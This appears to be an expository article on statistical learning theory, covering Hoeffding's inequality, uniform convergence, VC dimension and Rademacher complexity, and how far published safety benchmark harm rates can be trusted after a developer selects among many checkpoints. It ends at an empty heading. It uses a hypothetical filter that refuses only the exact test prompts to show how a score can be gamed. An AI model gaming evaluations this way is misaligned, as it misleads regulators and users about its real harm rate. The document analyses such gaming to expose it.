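# Uniform convergence and safety benchmark scores for models selected after many trials

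## What does a benchmark score estimate, and when is one score reliable?

In statistical learning theory, a set of models has the uniform convergence property if, as a test sample grows, the average error measured on that sample approaches the true error rate for every model in the set at the same time. When the property holds, an evaluator can trust a measured error rate regardless of how someone picked the model from the set. Developers estimate how often a language model (a program that generates text in reply to a prompt) behaves harmfully by running it on a safety benchmark, a fixed collection of test prompts with a rule for grading the replies. The theory matters for AI safety because developers often run many versions on the same benchmark before publishing one score, and regulators and customers may then read that score as the model's real rate of harmful behaviour. How far that reading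 is justified depends on the number of prompts and on how the developer arrived at the model.

### Loss, risk and the benchmark score

A safety benchmark might have 1,000 prompts and a grader that marks each reply harmful or harmless. The loss on a prompt is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The theory also allows partial marks, as long as every loss is between 0 and 1. If 50 of the 1,000 replies are harmful, the average loss is 0.05, and the benchmark score is a harm rate of 5%. Learning theorists call this average the empirical risk.

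The true risk is the model's expected loss on a new prompt from the probability distribution that produced the test prompts. For a model f and test prompts x₁, …, xₙ:

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ loss(f, xᵢ)  (empirical risk)

R(f) = E[loss(f, x)]  (true risk)

Anyone who has the prompts and the model can compute the benchmark score, R̂(f). Nobody can compute the population risk, R(f), directly, because it depends on the whole population of prompts. In *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) relate the two with an identity they admit is mathematically trivial: R(f) = R̂(f) + (R(f) − R̂(f)). The term in brackets is the generalization gap. When it is positive, the model is more harmful than its score suggests.

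Bounding the gap requires an assumption about where the prompts came from. The usual assumption is that they are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every prompt comes from the same distribution and no draw influences another. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies this to language models by treating benchmark questions as random draws from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population. In practice, benchmark developers write or collect prompts, and they cannot sample at random from all harmful requests because no complete list exists. The i.i.d. assumption is therefore an idealisation, and some benchmarks fit it much better than others.

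Developers also split their data into a training set for fitting the model, a validation set for comparing settings, and a test set for measuring the result. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls the split between training and test data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on, with anything allowed on the training set and models ranked by their results on the test set. The split is needed because a model can memorise its training examples and so score far better on them than on new ones. The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* calls this overfitting, which it defines as a large difference between the true risk of what an algorithm produces and its empirical risk.

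"Held-out" means only that the prompts were not used in training. A developer who uses a test set to choose between two checkpoints (saved states of a model from different points in its training) has used it as a validation set, even if it is still labeled a test set.

### Two quantities behind one percentage

A score of 5% can estimate either how often the model misbehaves on these 1,000 prompts or how often it would misbehave on prompts of this kind. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish these quantities in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), a report issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those. The report counts correct answers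 rather than harmful ones, but the same distinction applies to safety benchmarks, where true risk is the generalized quantity.

If a model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, its benchmark accuracy can be calculated exactly by running the 1,000 prompts and dividing the number of correct replies by 1,000. Most language models choose their words partly at random, however, so the score changes from run to run. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, notes that the scores from two runs of a single model can be further apart than the published scores of two competing models. A developer can average out this noise by running each prompt many times. Repeating the same prompts does not reduce the other source of error, which affects only estimates of generalized accuracy. A different draw of 1,000 prompts would have produced a different score, so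 generalized accuracy, unlike benchmark accuracy, needs a theorem about sampling prompts.

Miller separates the two sources by writing the variance of a score as (Var(x) + E[σ²])/n, where n is the number of questions, x is the model's average score on a question, and σ² is the variance of its scores over repeated answers to that question. In Miller's illustration, the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, which makes the first term 1/12 and the second 1/6. With 1,000 questions and one reply to each, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is about 1.6 percentage points. Repeating each question endlessly would determine benchmark accuracy exactly but still leave a standard error of 0.9 points on the generalized quantity, which only more questions can reduce.

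The choice of which accuracy to estimate can change the conclusion of a comparison between models. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, compares models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The error bars are wider for generalized accuracy, and some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Similarly, a claim that one model is safer than another could be right about the benchmark's prompts but unsupported for new ones.

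Safety claims are nearly always about the generalized quantity, because deployed models answer prompts that are not in the benchmark. But "prompts similar to those in the benchmark" may be a much narrower population than the prompts real users will send, and a larger sample from the narrower population does not remove that difference.

### Hoeffding's inequality for one fixed model

Suppose a developer finishes a model and freezes it, and only then does an evaluator draw 1,000 prompts and run the model on them once. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits the chance that the score lands far from the true risk. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives it for sums of bounded independent variables. For an average of n losses between 0 and 1 it becomes:

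P(|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

To turn this into a margin of error, choose an acceptable failure probability δ, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for t:

t = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. With n = 1,000, the margin is √(3.69/2,000), or about 0.043 (4.3 percentage points). A measured harm rate of 5% is then compatible with a true rate from 0.7% to 9.3%. A regulator who worries only that the true rate is higher than the measured rate can use the one-sided version, which replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ) and reduces the margin to 3.9 points.

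| Test prompts | Two-sided margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | ±30.4 points |
| 100 | ±13.6 points |
| 1,000 | ±4.3 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 points |

The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so a small margin requires many prompts, about 18,400 for a margin of one point. The margin does not depend on the size of the model or the size of the prompt population.

The 95% describes how often the procedure works over many draws of the prompts. Once a particular set of prompts has been drawn, the interval around its score either contains the true risk or does not. If a hundred laboratories each drew their own 1,000 prompts from the same distribution and tested the same frozen model, on average at least 95 of them would get a score within 4.3 points of the true risk. The rest could not tell from their own results that their scores were further off.

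Hoeffding's margin of ±4.3 points is cautious because the inequality must hold even for the least favourable harm rate. Miller instead recommends the central limit theorem, which approximates the distribution of an average by a bell curve. When each reply is graded harmful or harmless, the standard error is √(R̂(1 − R̂)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. With 50 harmful replies out of 1,000, the margin is ±1.4 points, about a third of Hoeffding's.

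The narrower interval relies on an approximation that needs a large n. *Position* (2025) argues against using the central limit theorem on evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items, and takes one of its examples from a tool-use benchmark of 20 questions. At that size the formula can fail. If all 20 replies are harmless, it gives a standard error of zero, which would mean complete certainty about the true harm rate. Hoeffding's inequality is valid at every n, and learning theorists accept its wider interval mainly because it is easy to extend from one model to many.

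Both intervals are valid only if the prompts are independent. If the 1,000 prompts are 100 requests in ten phrasings each, and the model treats all phrasings of a request alike, the evaluator has only 100 independent observations, and the Hoeffding margin is ±13.6 points. The same effect occurs in real benchmarks. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and when Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. Readers of a safety score can often check for this problem by asking how many distinct requests the prompts contain.

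### Where the proof needs the model to be independent of the prompts

The argument behind Hoeffding's inequality is short, and it shows what goes wrong when a developer looks at scores before choosing a model. Write Zᵢ for the loss on prompt i and R for the true risk. For any positive number s, the score exceeds R by at least t exactly when exp(s · Σ(Zᵢ − R)) is at least exp(snt). Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can be much larger than its mean, then gives:

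P(R̂ − R ≥ t) ≤ exp(−snt) · E[exp(s · Σ(Zᵢ − R))]

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and if the losses are independent, the expectation of that product is the product of n expectations. Hoeffding's lemma bounds each expectation by exp(s²/8) if Zᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and has mean R. Setting s = 4t then gives the bound exp(−2nt²). The same steps work for scores that fall below R, which is the dangerous direction for a harm rate. Adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

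The proof requires the losses to be independent of one another and each to have mean R. For a frozen model, both conditions follow from the i.i.d. draw of the prompts. Training can involve randomness, such as random starting weights or a shuffled training set. As long as that randomness is independent of the draw of the test prompts, the model can be treated as fixed and the prompts remain a fresh sample. Hardt and Recht state the result for a single function chosen independently of the sample, and warn that the analysis does not apply directly to predictors that depend on the data.

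For example, a developer could take a model with a true harm rate of 20% and add a filter that refuses only exact copies of the 1,000 test prompts. The score would then be 0%, but the true risk would still be about 20%, assuming that a new prompt will almost never match one on the list. This gap is nearly five times Hoeffding's margin, and it appears on every draw of the prompts because the developer builds a new filter for each draw. In the proof, each Zᵢ now has mean 0, but the lemma requires mean R. If an evaluator tested the same filtered model on 1,000 fresh prompts, the inequality would apply again and the score would very probably be near 20%.

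Ordinary development does something similar in a milder way. A team saves 50 checkpoints, runs each of them on the benchmark and publishes the one with the lowest harm rate. The test set still counts as held-out because no test prompt was used in training, but which model gets published now depends on the prompts, since another draw might well have put a different checkpoint first. Among checkpoints with similar true risk, the one that comes first is likely to have been drawn few prompts that were difficult for it, and its measured harm rate is then lower than its true risk. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, uses a cartoon about jelly beans to show that if enough colours are tested for a link with acne, one of them will pass the usual threshold for statistical significance.

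This worry dates back to at least 1973, when a textbook by Duda and Hart, quoted by Hardt and Recht, described repeated refinement against the same test data as a form of "training on the testing data". Hardt and Recht add that popular test sets are often used for tens of thousands of evaluations. Hoeffding's inequality applies to each of the 50 checkpoints individually, with a failure probability of at most 5%. It does not give the same guarantee for the checkpoint that the team picked after seeing all 50 scores, whose score gets published.

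## When does a single bound cover every model in a class?

A developer who picks one of 50 checkpoints after seeing all their scores needs a bound that holds for all 50 at once. The oldest theorem of this kind predates machine learning and is about thresholds.

### All thresholds at once

Suppose a model complies with every harmful request in a benchmark, and its developer puts a filter in front of it. The filter gives each prompt a suspicion score and refuses the prompt if that score is above a threshold *a*. The harm rate at threshold *a* is the share of prompts that score *a* or lower. The developer can run the 1,000 test prompts through the filter once and read off the measured harm rate for every threshold. Because *a* can be any number, this amounts to testing infinitely many filtered models on one set of prompts.

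For a threshold fixed in advance, the law of large numbers guarantees that the measured harm rate approaches the true one as n grows. In 1933 Valery Glivenko and Francesco Cantelli proved a stronger result, now called the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem, that the largest gap between the two rates over all thresholds also shrinks to zero.

The proof replaces the infinitely many thresholds with a finite grid. For simplicity, we assume that the true harm rate rises smoothly with the threshold a, and we mark the 99 thresholds at which it equals 1%, 2% and so on up to 99%. If the measured rate is within t of the true rate at all 99, it is within t plus one percentage point at every threshold in between, because neither rate can fall as the threshold rises. A finer grid makes the extra error as small as we like. The grid depends only on the population of prompts, so it is fixed before the test prompts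 are drawn, and the developer does not need to know where it lies.

The Soviet mathematicians Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, extended this from thresholds to arbitrary collections of events. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had the results in draft in July 1966 and announced them in 1968, three years before the proofs appeared. For a safety benchmark, the event that belongs to a model is "this model's reply to the prompt is harmful". The frequency of the event in the sample is the benchmark score, and its probability is the true risk. Their central quantity is the supremum deviation:

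Δ = sup |R̂(f) − R(f)|, taken over all models f in the class F

The model class F is a set of models specified before the prompts are drawn. For each draw, Δ is the supremum of the gaps across the class, which can be thought of as the maximum, or the gap of the model with the most misleading score. The class has the uniform convergence property if, for any t above zero, the probability that Δ exceeds t falls to zero as n grows. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, also require that one sample size work for every model in the class and every distribution of prompts.

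### Why the developer may choose after seeing the scores

Let f̂ be the model that the developer publishes. If f̂ belongs to the class, then

|R̂(f̂) − R(f̂)| ≤ Δ

because the largest gap in the class is at least as large as the gap of any one member. It follows that the probability of a gap of t or more for the published model is at most the probability that Δ is t or more. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, use this step to get from models fixed in advance to models chosen with the data in view.

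The inequality holds however the developer chooses the model. The developer may take the model with the lowest harm rate, or read all the replies before deciding. Even a dishonest developer who searches the class for the model whose measured harm rate is furthest below its true rate will find a gap of at most Δ.

The same quantity limits how much a developer can lose by trusting the scores. Let f̂ now be the model with the lowest measured harm rate and f* the one with the lowest true risk. Then

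R(f̂) ≤ R̂(f̂) + Δ ≤ R̂(f*) + Δ ≤ R(f*) + 2Δ

where the middle step holds because f̂ has the lowest score. If Δ is at most 7 points, the model with the best score is at most 14 points more harmful than the best model in the class.

### Finite classes

What remains is to show that Δ is small. For a class of k models, Hoeffding's inequality and one elementary fact of probability are enough. Call a draw of the prompts misleading for a model if that model's score lands at least t away from its true risk. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a misleading draw to 2 · exp(−2nt²) for each model separately. Δ reaches t exactly when the draw is misleading for at least one of the k models, and the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). Therefore

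P(Δ ≥ t) ≤ 2k · exp(−2nt²)

Solving for t as in the one-model case gives the margin that holds for all k models together:

t = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

For 1,000 models fixed in advance, ln(2k/δ) is ln(40,000), or about 10.6. With 1,000 prompts, the margin is √(10.6/2,000), or about 7.3 points, compared with 4.3 points for a single model.

| Models fixed in advance | Margin with 1,000 prompts | Prompts needed for ±4.3 points |
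|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±4.3 points | 1,000 |
| 50 | ±6.2 points | 2,100 |
| 1,000 | ±7.3 points | 2,900 |
| 1,000,000 | ±9.4 points | 4,700 |

The margin grows slowly with the number of models, k, because k appears inside a logarithm, so each tenfold increase in k adds only 2.3 to the numerator. Some textbooks give a simpler, looser form. Hardt and Recht divide by n where the derivation above has 2n, which would put the margin for 1,000 models at about 10 points.

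The union bound does not require the models to be independent, so it applies even to checkpoints from one training run, which behave very similarly. However, it ignores that similarity. If two checkpoints are nearly identical, most draws of test items that give a misleading score for one also do so for the other, and adding the two probabilities counts those draws twice. The margin needed for a class of near-duplicates can therefore be much smaller than the formula's.

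The union bound gives the filter's 99 grid thresholds a joint margin of 6.4 points. By the grid argument, the measured harm rate is therefore within 7.4 points of the true rate at every threshold, including one the developer chooses after seeing the results.

A developer can also cover an infinite list of models by dividing the failure probability unevenly. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give each model a weight, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow the i-th model a failure probability of δ times its weight. With weights of 6/(π²i²), the margin is 4.6 points for the first model and 9.5 for the thousandth. The developer must write down the order before the draw, and benefits from the ordering only if the published model was near the top.

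### Infinite classes and the second sample

The grid worked because raising a threshold never lowers the harm rate. Most classes of models can't be ordered this way, so Vapnik and Chervonenkis needed another way to reduce infinitely many models to finitely many.

A finite test can produce only finitely many results. If every reply is either harmful or harmless, a model's results on n prompts form one of 2ⁿ possible patterns of zeros and ones. Models with the same pattern have the same score, but their true risks can still differ because true risk depends on prompts outside the sample.

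Their solution, called symmetrisation, is to replace the true risk with the score on an imaginary second sample of n prompts, which Hardt and Recht call a "ghost sample". Suppose that some model's score on the real sample is more than t away from its true risk. The second sample is independent of the first, so we can treat this model as fixed when scoring it on the second sample, even though the first sample singled it out. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses the variance to limit deviations, then implies that the model's second score is within t/2 of its true risk with probability at least one half, provided that n is at least 2/t². When that happens, the two scores differ by more than t/2. So the probability that Δ exceeds t is at most twice the probability that some model's two scores differ by more than t/2.

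Only the results on 2n prompts now matter. To bound the difference between the two scores, pair each real prompt with an imaginary one and toss a coin to decide whether to swap them. All 2n prompts come from the same distribution, so the swaps leave every probability unchanged. For any one pattern of losses on the 2n prompts, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the coin tosses produce a difference above t/2 to 2 · exp(−nt²/8). The union bound then runs over patterns instead of models. Vapnik and Chervonenkis, who used all reorderings of the 2n prompts in place of coin tosses, obtained

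P(Δ > t) ≤ 4 · G(2n) · exp(−nt²/8)

Here G is the growth function, and G(m) is the largest number of different loss patterns the class can produce on any m prompts. It plays the role that k played for a finite class.

For the filter with an adjustable threshold, G(m) is only m + 1. Raising the threshold lets the m prompts through one at a time, from least to most suspicious, so the pattern changes only m times. In a class that contains a model for every possible pattern, G(2n) is 2²ⁿ, which grows faster than the exponential term shrinks, so the bound never becomes useful.

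### VC dimension

Counting patterns directly is hard for most classes, but the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension summarises the growth function in one number. A class shatters a set of prompts if it can produce every possible loss pattern on them, and its VC dimension d is the size of the largest set it shatters. The threshold filter has a VC dimension of 1. It can allow or block any single prompt, but if two prompts have different suspicion scores, it cannot allow the more suspicious one and block the other.

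Sauer's lemma relates the dimension to the growth function:

G(m) ≤ Σ C(m, i), summed from i = 0 to d, which is at most (em/d)ᵈ once m > d + 1

C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i prompts out of m. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove the lemma by showing that the class produces at most as many patterns on m prompts as there are subsets of those prompts that it shatters. A class of dimension d shatters no subset with more than d members, and the sum counts all subsets up to that size. Several people found the lemma independently around 1970, for different purposes.

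The lemma implies that a growth function is either 2ᵐ for every m or, from some point on, no larger than a polynomial in m. With d = 10 and 2,000 prompts, the number of patterns is at most about 10²⁷, compared with 10⁶⁰² for a class without restrictions. Inserting Sauer's bound into the inequality of Vapnik and Chervonenkis gives a margin for any class of dimension d:

t = √( 8 · (d · ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ)) / n )

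These margins are wide. For d = 10 and 1,000 prompts, the formula gives ±73 points, and reaching ±5 takes about 408,000 prompts. With 1,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, the version that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove for teaching purposes gives a margin above 100 points for any class. Even with its exact growth function of 2n + 1, the threshold filter gets ±31 points, compared with ±7.4 from the simple grid argument. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with a constant that Pascal Massart later proved, gives a sharp result for this class of ±4.3 points for all thresholds together, the same as for a single model.

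The constants come from the method of proof, and more careful arguments improve them. In the sharpest general result, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David state it, the number of prompts needed for a margin of t lies between two unspecified constant multiples of (d + ln(1/δ))/t². For an evaluator, this means the number of prompts must grow in proportion to the dimension d.

A class's VC dimension can differ from its number of adjustable parameters. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a family of classifiers whose only parameter is the frequency of a sine wave. Its VC dimension is infinite, because any number of points can be placed so that some frequency produces each possible pattern of labels on them. A class of a million thresholds, by contrast, has VC dimension 1.

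### Rademacher complexity

VC dimension also ignores the distribution of prompts. A class may be able to shatter some strange set of prompts that users would never send, and its dimension counts that ability in full. Rademacher complexity measures the class on the prompts that actually occur. Toss a fair coin for each test prompt and record σᵢ = +1 or −1. Then find the model whose losses best match the coin tosses, and average over coins and prompts:

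Rad = E[ sup (1/n) · Σ σᵢ · loss(f, xᵢ) ], with the supremum over all f in the class

A class with one model has a Rademacher complexity of zero, since a fixed list of losses matches random signs no better than chance. A class that contains every loss pattern has a complexity of one half, because some model is harmful on exactly the prompts whose coin came up +1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

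R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2 · Rad + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) proves this in three steps. First, replacing a single prompt changes the largest gap by at most 1/n, so McDiarmid's inequality limits how far that gap can be from its average, which gives the last term. Symmetrisation with a second sample then bounds that average by the average of the largest difference between a model's scores on the two samples. Finally, attaching random signs to the per-prompt differences doesn't change their distribution, and the expression splits into two terms, each equal to Rad.

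Unlike the union bound, the Rademacher bound depends on how similar the models are. For 1,000 identical copies of one model, the one-sided union bound gives a margin of 7.0 points, while the Rademacher bound gives 3.9, the same as for a single model. If 1,000 checkpoints differ only on a fixed 1% of the prompt population, the Rademacher margin is at most 5.0 points. For 1,000 unrelated models, the union bound is tighter. An evaluator can also estimate the complexity from the test prompts, but this makes the last term somewhat larger.

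Rademacher complexity bounds the supremum deviation from both below and above, a standard result included in *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (2022). If a class can match random signs well on n prompts, some model in it is likely to have a misleading score on n prompts, so a better proof cannot give a small uniform bound.

### What finite VC dimension is necessary and sufficient for

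For losses of 0 or 1, a class converges uniformly at a single rate for every distribution of prompts if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Learning theorists call this the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. In ordinary classification, the same condition determines whether a class is learnable, meaning that some procedure can find a nearly optimal member given enough examples from any distribution.

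Finite VC dimension is sufficient by Sauer's lemma. To see that it is also necessary, suppose the dimension is infinite. Then for any n, the class shatters some set of 2n prompts. Suppose the population consists of only these prompts, all equally likely. A sample of n includes at most half of them, and the class contains a model that is harmless on every sampled prompt and harmful on all the others. Its score is 0%, but its true risk is at least 50%. Such a model exists for every draw and every n, so no number of prompts is enough for all distributions.

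The argument also applies to large finite dimensions. A class of finite dimension that shatters 2,000 prompts eventually converges, but with 1,000 test prompts there is a population on which some member's score is wrong by at least 50 points. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) presents the theorem as a relation between VC dimension, sample size, accuracy and confidence. For someone with a fixed benchmark, this relation is more useful than knowing only that the dimension is finite.

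A class with infinite dimension can still converge uniformly under a particular distribution. If the population contained only 500 different prompts, any class would converge on it, since no class could produce more than 2⁵⁰⁰ patterns however large n became. Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed that a class converges under a given distribution exactly when the expected logarithm of the number of patterns on n prompts, divided by n, goes to zero as n grows. It also matters for classes of large networks that an infinite dimension does not prove a given developer's score is wrong, because the developer may have picked a model whose gap is far smaller than Δ.

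### A class where every score is reliable until someone chooses

Von Luxburg and Schölkopf illustrate the failure of uniform convergence with a classifier that memorises its sample, much like the filter that refuses only exact copies of the test prompts. The safety version of their example is the class of all models that refuse exactly n listed prompts and comply with all others. If the population consists of harmful requests so varied that no list of n prompts covers a noticeable share of it, every model in this class has a true risk of practically 100%. If the evaluator fixes one model and then draws n test prompts, hardly any will be on that model's list, so its score will also be close to 100%. Hoeffding's inequality therefore holds for each fixed model. But for any n different test prompts, the class also contains the model that lists exactly those prompts. That model scores 0% but complies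 with every other harmful request, so the supremum deviation is practically 100 points on every draw.

Uniform convergence fails for this class because the lists are as long as the test, which gives the class a VC dimension of n. The class is neither vague nor dependent on the test, since it can be described completely before the first prompt is drawn. If the lists stay at 1,000 entries while the benchmark grows, uniform convergence holds. On 10,000 test prompts a model can refuse at most a tenth of them, so the largest gap is 10 points. On 100,000 prompts it is 1 point, although the general VC formula still gives ±71 points because it has to allow for less favorable populations. If the class contains lists of every finite length, its dimension is infinite, and the gap never closes however large the benchmark is.

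### What the theorem requires

Selecting a model after many trials invalidates a one-model bound but not a uniform convergence bound, which is designed to cover the selected model, with a wider margin. If a developer fixes 50 checkpoints, tests them all on 1,000 prompts and publishes the best one with a score of 5%, that model's true harm rate is at most 11.2%, with 95% confidence. The uniform bound fails when its conditions do not hold, and two of these conditions concern the class.

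A single bound covers every model in a class only if the developer fixes the class before the test prompts are drawn. The class must include every model the developer might have built for any draw of the prompts. A developer who copies the test prompts into a refusal list has produced only one model, but other draws would have led to other lists. The class therefore contains all the listed-prompt models, and setting k = 1 in the formula would give far too small a margin. Averaging the weights of two checkpoints also creates a model outside the original class. If the developer announces in advance that any two of 1,000 checkpoints may be merged in equal parts, the class has 500,500 members and the margin rises from 7.3 to 9.2 points. If the developer thinks of merging only after seeing the scores, the bound for the original 1,000 does not cover the result. When a class grows with feedback,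 this problem recurs at every step.

The class must also be small relative to the number of test prompts, whether its size is measured by ln k, VC dimension or Rademacher complexity. An evaluator can check this only if the developer describes the class. The winning score and the number of test prompts are not enough to calculate the margin, which also depends on the size of the class.

The other two conditions apply to a single model as well, but violations do more harm when the class is large. The prompts must be independent draws from one distribution. The benchmark of 100 requests in ten phrasings each violates this condition, so its margin for 1,000 fixed models is ±23 points instead of ±7.3. The loss must also be bounded. Every margin is ten times as wide on a severity scale from 0 to 10 as on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.073 becomes 0.73. If the loss has no upper limit, the theorem gives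 no margin. Suppose a model causes one million dollars of damage on one prompt in 100,000 and none on the rest. Its average damage is ten dollars per prompt, but 99% of samples of 1,000 prompts would show an average of zero.

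## Can the class be every network a developer might train?

Before anyone draws a test prompt, a developer can define the class as every network of a given architecture, meaning every possible setting of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The class then includes every checkpoint, fine-tuned version and merger of checkpoints with that architecture. A uniform bound would cover whichever one the developer publishes, however many trials came first, but the enormous size of the class is a difficulty.

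### Counting the networks

If each weight is stored as a 16-bit number, as is common, an architecture with W weights allows at most 2¹⁶ᵂ different networks. This class is finite, so the union bound applies. With 1,000 prompts, the bound's margin exceeds 100 percentage points once W exceeds 180. Learning theorists call such a bound vacuous, because a harm rate cannot exceed 100%. For a language model with 4 billion weights, a margin of 5 points would require nearly nine trillion prompts.

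This count may seem unfair, since many settings of the weights produce the same replies. VC dimension ignores such duplicates, but it does not help. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, studied networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For W weights in L layers, the largest possible VC dimension d satisfies

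c · W · L · log(W/L) ≤ d ≤ C · W · L · log W

where c and C are constants. The lower bound comes from a network that stores a table of desired outputs in the binary digits of some of its weights and uses its later layers to read the digits off. By their formula, 508 weights in 43 layers are enough to shatter 2,000 inputs. That already allows an error of 50 points with 1,000 test prompts, so a better proof cannot rescue the bound. The general VC formula gives up much earlier, at a dimension of 22. Language models contain other operations, so the result does not apply to them exactly, but they have billions of weights and there is little reason to think them less flexible.

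The class is very large even when a developer changes only the instructions placed before each user's prompt and not the model's weights. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that the number of possible instructions is the vocabulary size raised to the power of their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the class of all 20-token instructions has a margin of 33 points on 1,000 test prompts. The margin becomes vacuous when the instructions are 185 tokens long.

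A vacuous bound covers the worst model in the class, which training may never come near. Much of the research on large networks is therefore about whether the class can be restricted to the models that training reaches.

### Random labels

Most of this research is about the gap between a network's error on its training examples and its true risk, but the same theorems apply to a test set.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, after replacing every label with a random one. This left no relation between pictures and labels to learn. An Inception-type network with about 1.6 million weights still reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures, but got 9.8% on test pictures, about what guessing achieves. With the true labels and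 no explicit regularization (such as penalties on large weights), the same network reached 100% in training and 86% on the test. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels.

The experiment comes close to measuring Rademacher complexity, which is defined by how well a class can match random signs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the complexity of these networks is near its maximum, which makes the Rademacher bound vacuous. They also prove that a two-layer ReLU network with two weights per example plus one per input dimension can fit any labelling of a sample.

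*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why the random-label experiment counts against the claim that the training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, reaches only a small and simple part of the architecture's class. If the reachable class were simple, training error would have to be close to true risk on any data, including data with random labels. True risk on the random labels is about 90%, but training error was zero. Training on real labels might still reach a much smaller set of models than training on random labels, and uniform convergence might hold over that set.

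### A failure over the models that training reaches

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested the narrower claim by making the class as small as possible. For a collection of training sets with total probability at least 1 − δ, the class contains only the models that the algorithm produces from those sets. Removing any of these models would leave some of the algorithm's own outputs uncovered. Each collection has a largest gap between true risk and training error, taken over every pairing of a model in the class with a training set in the collection. The tightest uniform bound for that algorithm and population is the smallest value of this gap over all such collections.

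Their main example is a linear classifier. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1 and two parts, a short signal that depends only on y, and D coordinates of random noise whose squared length is about 32. The classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step on m training examples, with D much larger than m. Its noise weights are then the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. The sign of its output is its prediction, and the outputs are easy to work out:

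- On a new input, the signal contributes 4y and the noise contributes almost nothing, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The output is about 4y, which is correct.
- On a training example, the noise matches its own copy in the weights and adds 32y. The output is about 36y, also correct.
- On a training example with its noise reversed, the noise contributes −32y. The output is about −28y, which is wrong.

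The classifier therefore has almost no error on training or test data, but it gets every noise-reversed training example wrong. Since the noise is symmetric around zero, the reversed training set is exactly as likely to be drawn as the original. The collection may leave out a share δ of all draws, but it must leave out the same draws for every model. If δ is at most 1/4, the collection must contain both some training set and its reversed version. The model trained on the original set has a true risk near 0% but an error of 100% on the reversed set, so the tightest uniform bound is close to 100 points, even though every model in the class has a true risk near 0%.

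Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1. They moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified every point in this new data set, even though its test error kept falling as the training set grew. In a separate experiment on handwritten digits, test error fell roughly as m⁻⁰·⁴³, where m is the number of training examples, but two published bounds grew at least as fast as m⁰·⁶⁸, so more data made the guarantees worse. The bounds behaved better with larger training batches.

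In the linear example the misleading error rate is too high, whereas a regulator reading safety scores mainly fears one that is too low. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem would not apply to a purely one-sided uniform bound, but they know of no easy way to make the existing tools purely one-sided. The theorem also does not rule out that uniform convergence could succeed when training uses explicit regularization.

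Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that uniform convergence can still do part of the work if it is applied to a stand-in for the trained model. For a trained model f̂ and a stand-in Q, they split the expected gap into three parts:

E[R(f̂) − R̂(f̂)] = E[R(f̂) − R(Q)] + E[R(Q) − R̂(Q)] + E[R̂(Q) − R̂(f̂)]

Only the middle part needs a uniform bound, which must cover the possible stand-ins. In one of their examples, the inputs are strings of bits, and the trained classifier errs only on the exact opposites of its training strings. Uniform convergence fails for the same reason as before, since a training set of all the opposites is just as likely. The stand-in replaces the first few bits of every training string at random and averages over the replacements. The expected true risk stays the same, but the errors no longer fall only on the exact opposites.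 With 1,000 training strings of 100 bits, replacing 20 bits lowers their bound on the expected gap to 1.4 points.

The reply shows that the failure can come from a small amount of detail that hardly affects true risk. But its method requires finding a suitable stand-in for each algorithm and controlling the other two parts by different means. In its analysis of linear regression, the part that uniform convergence leaves unexplained tends to the variance of the label noise, not to zero. Neither paper gives a number that an evaluator could use for a deployed language model.

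### Paying by description length

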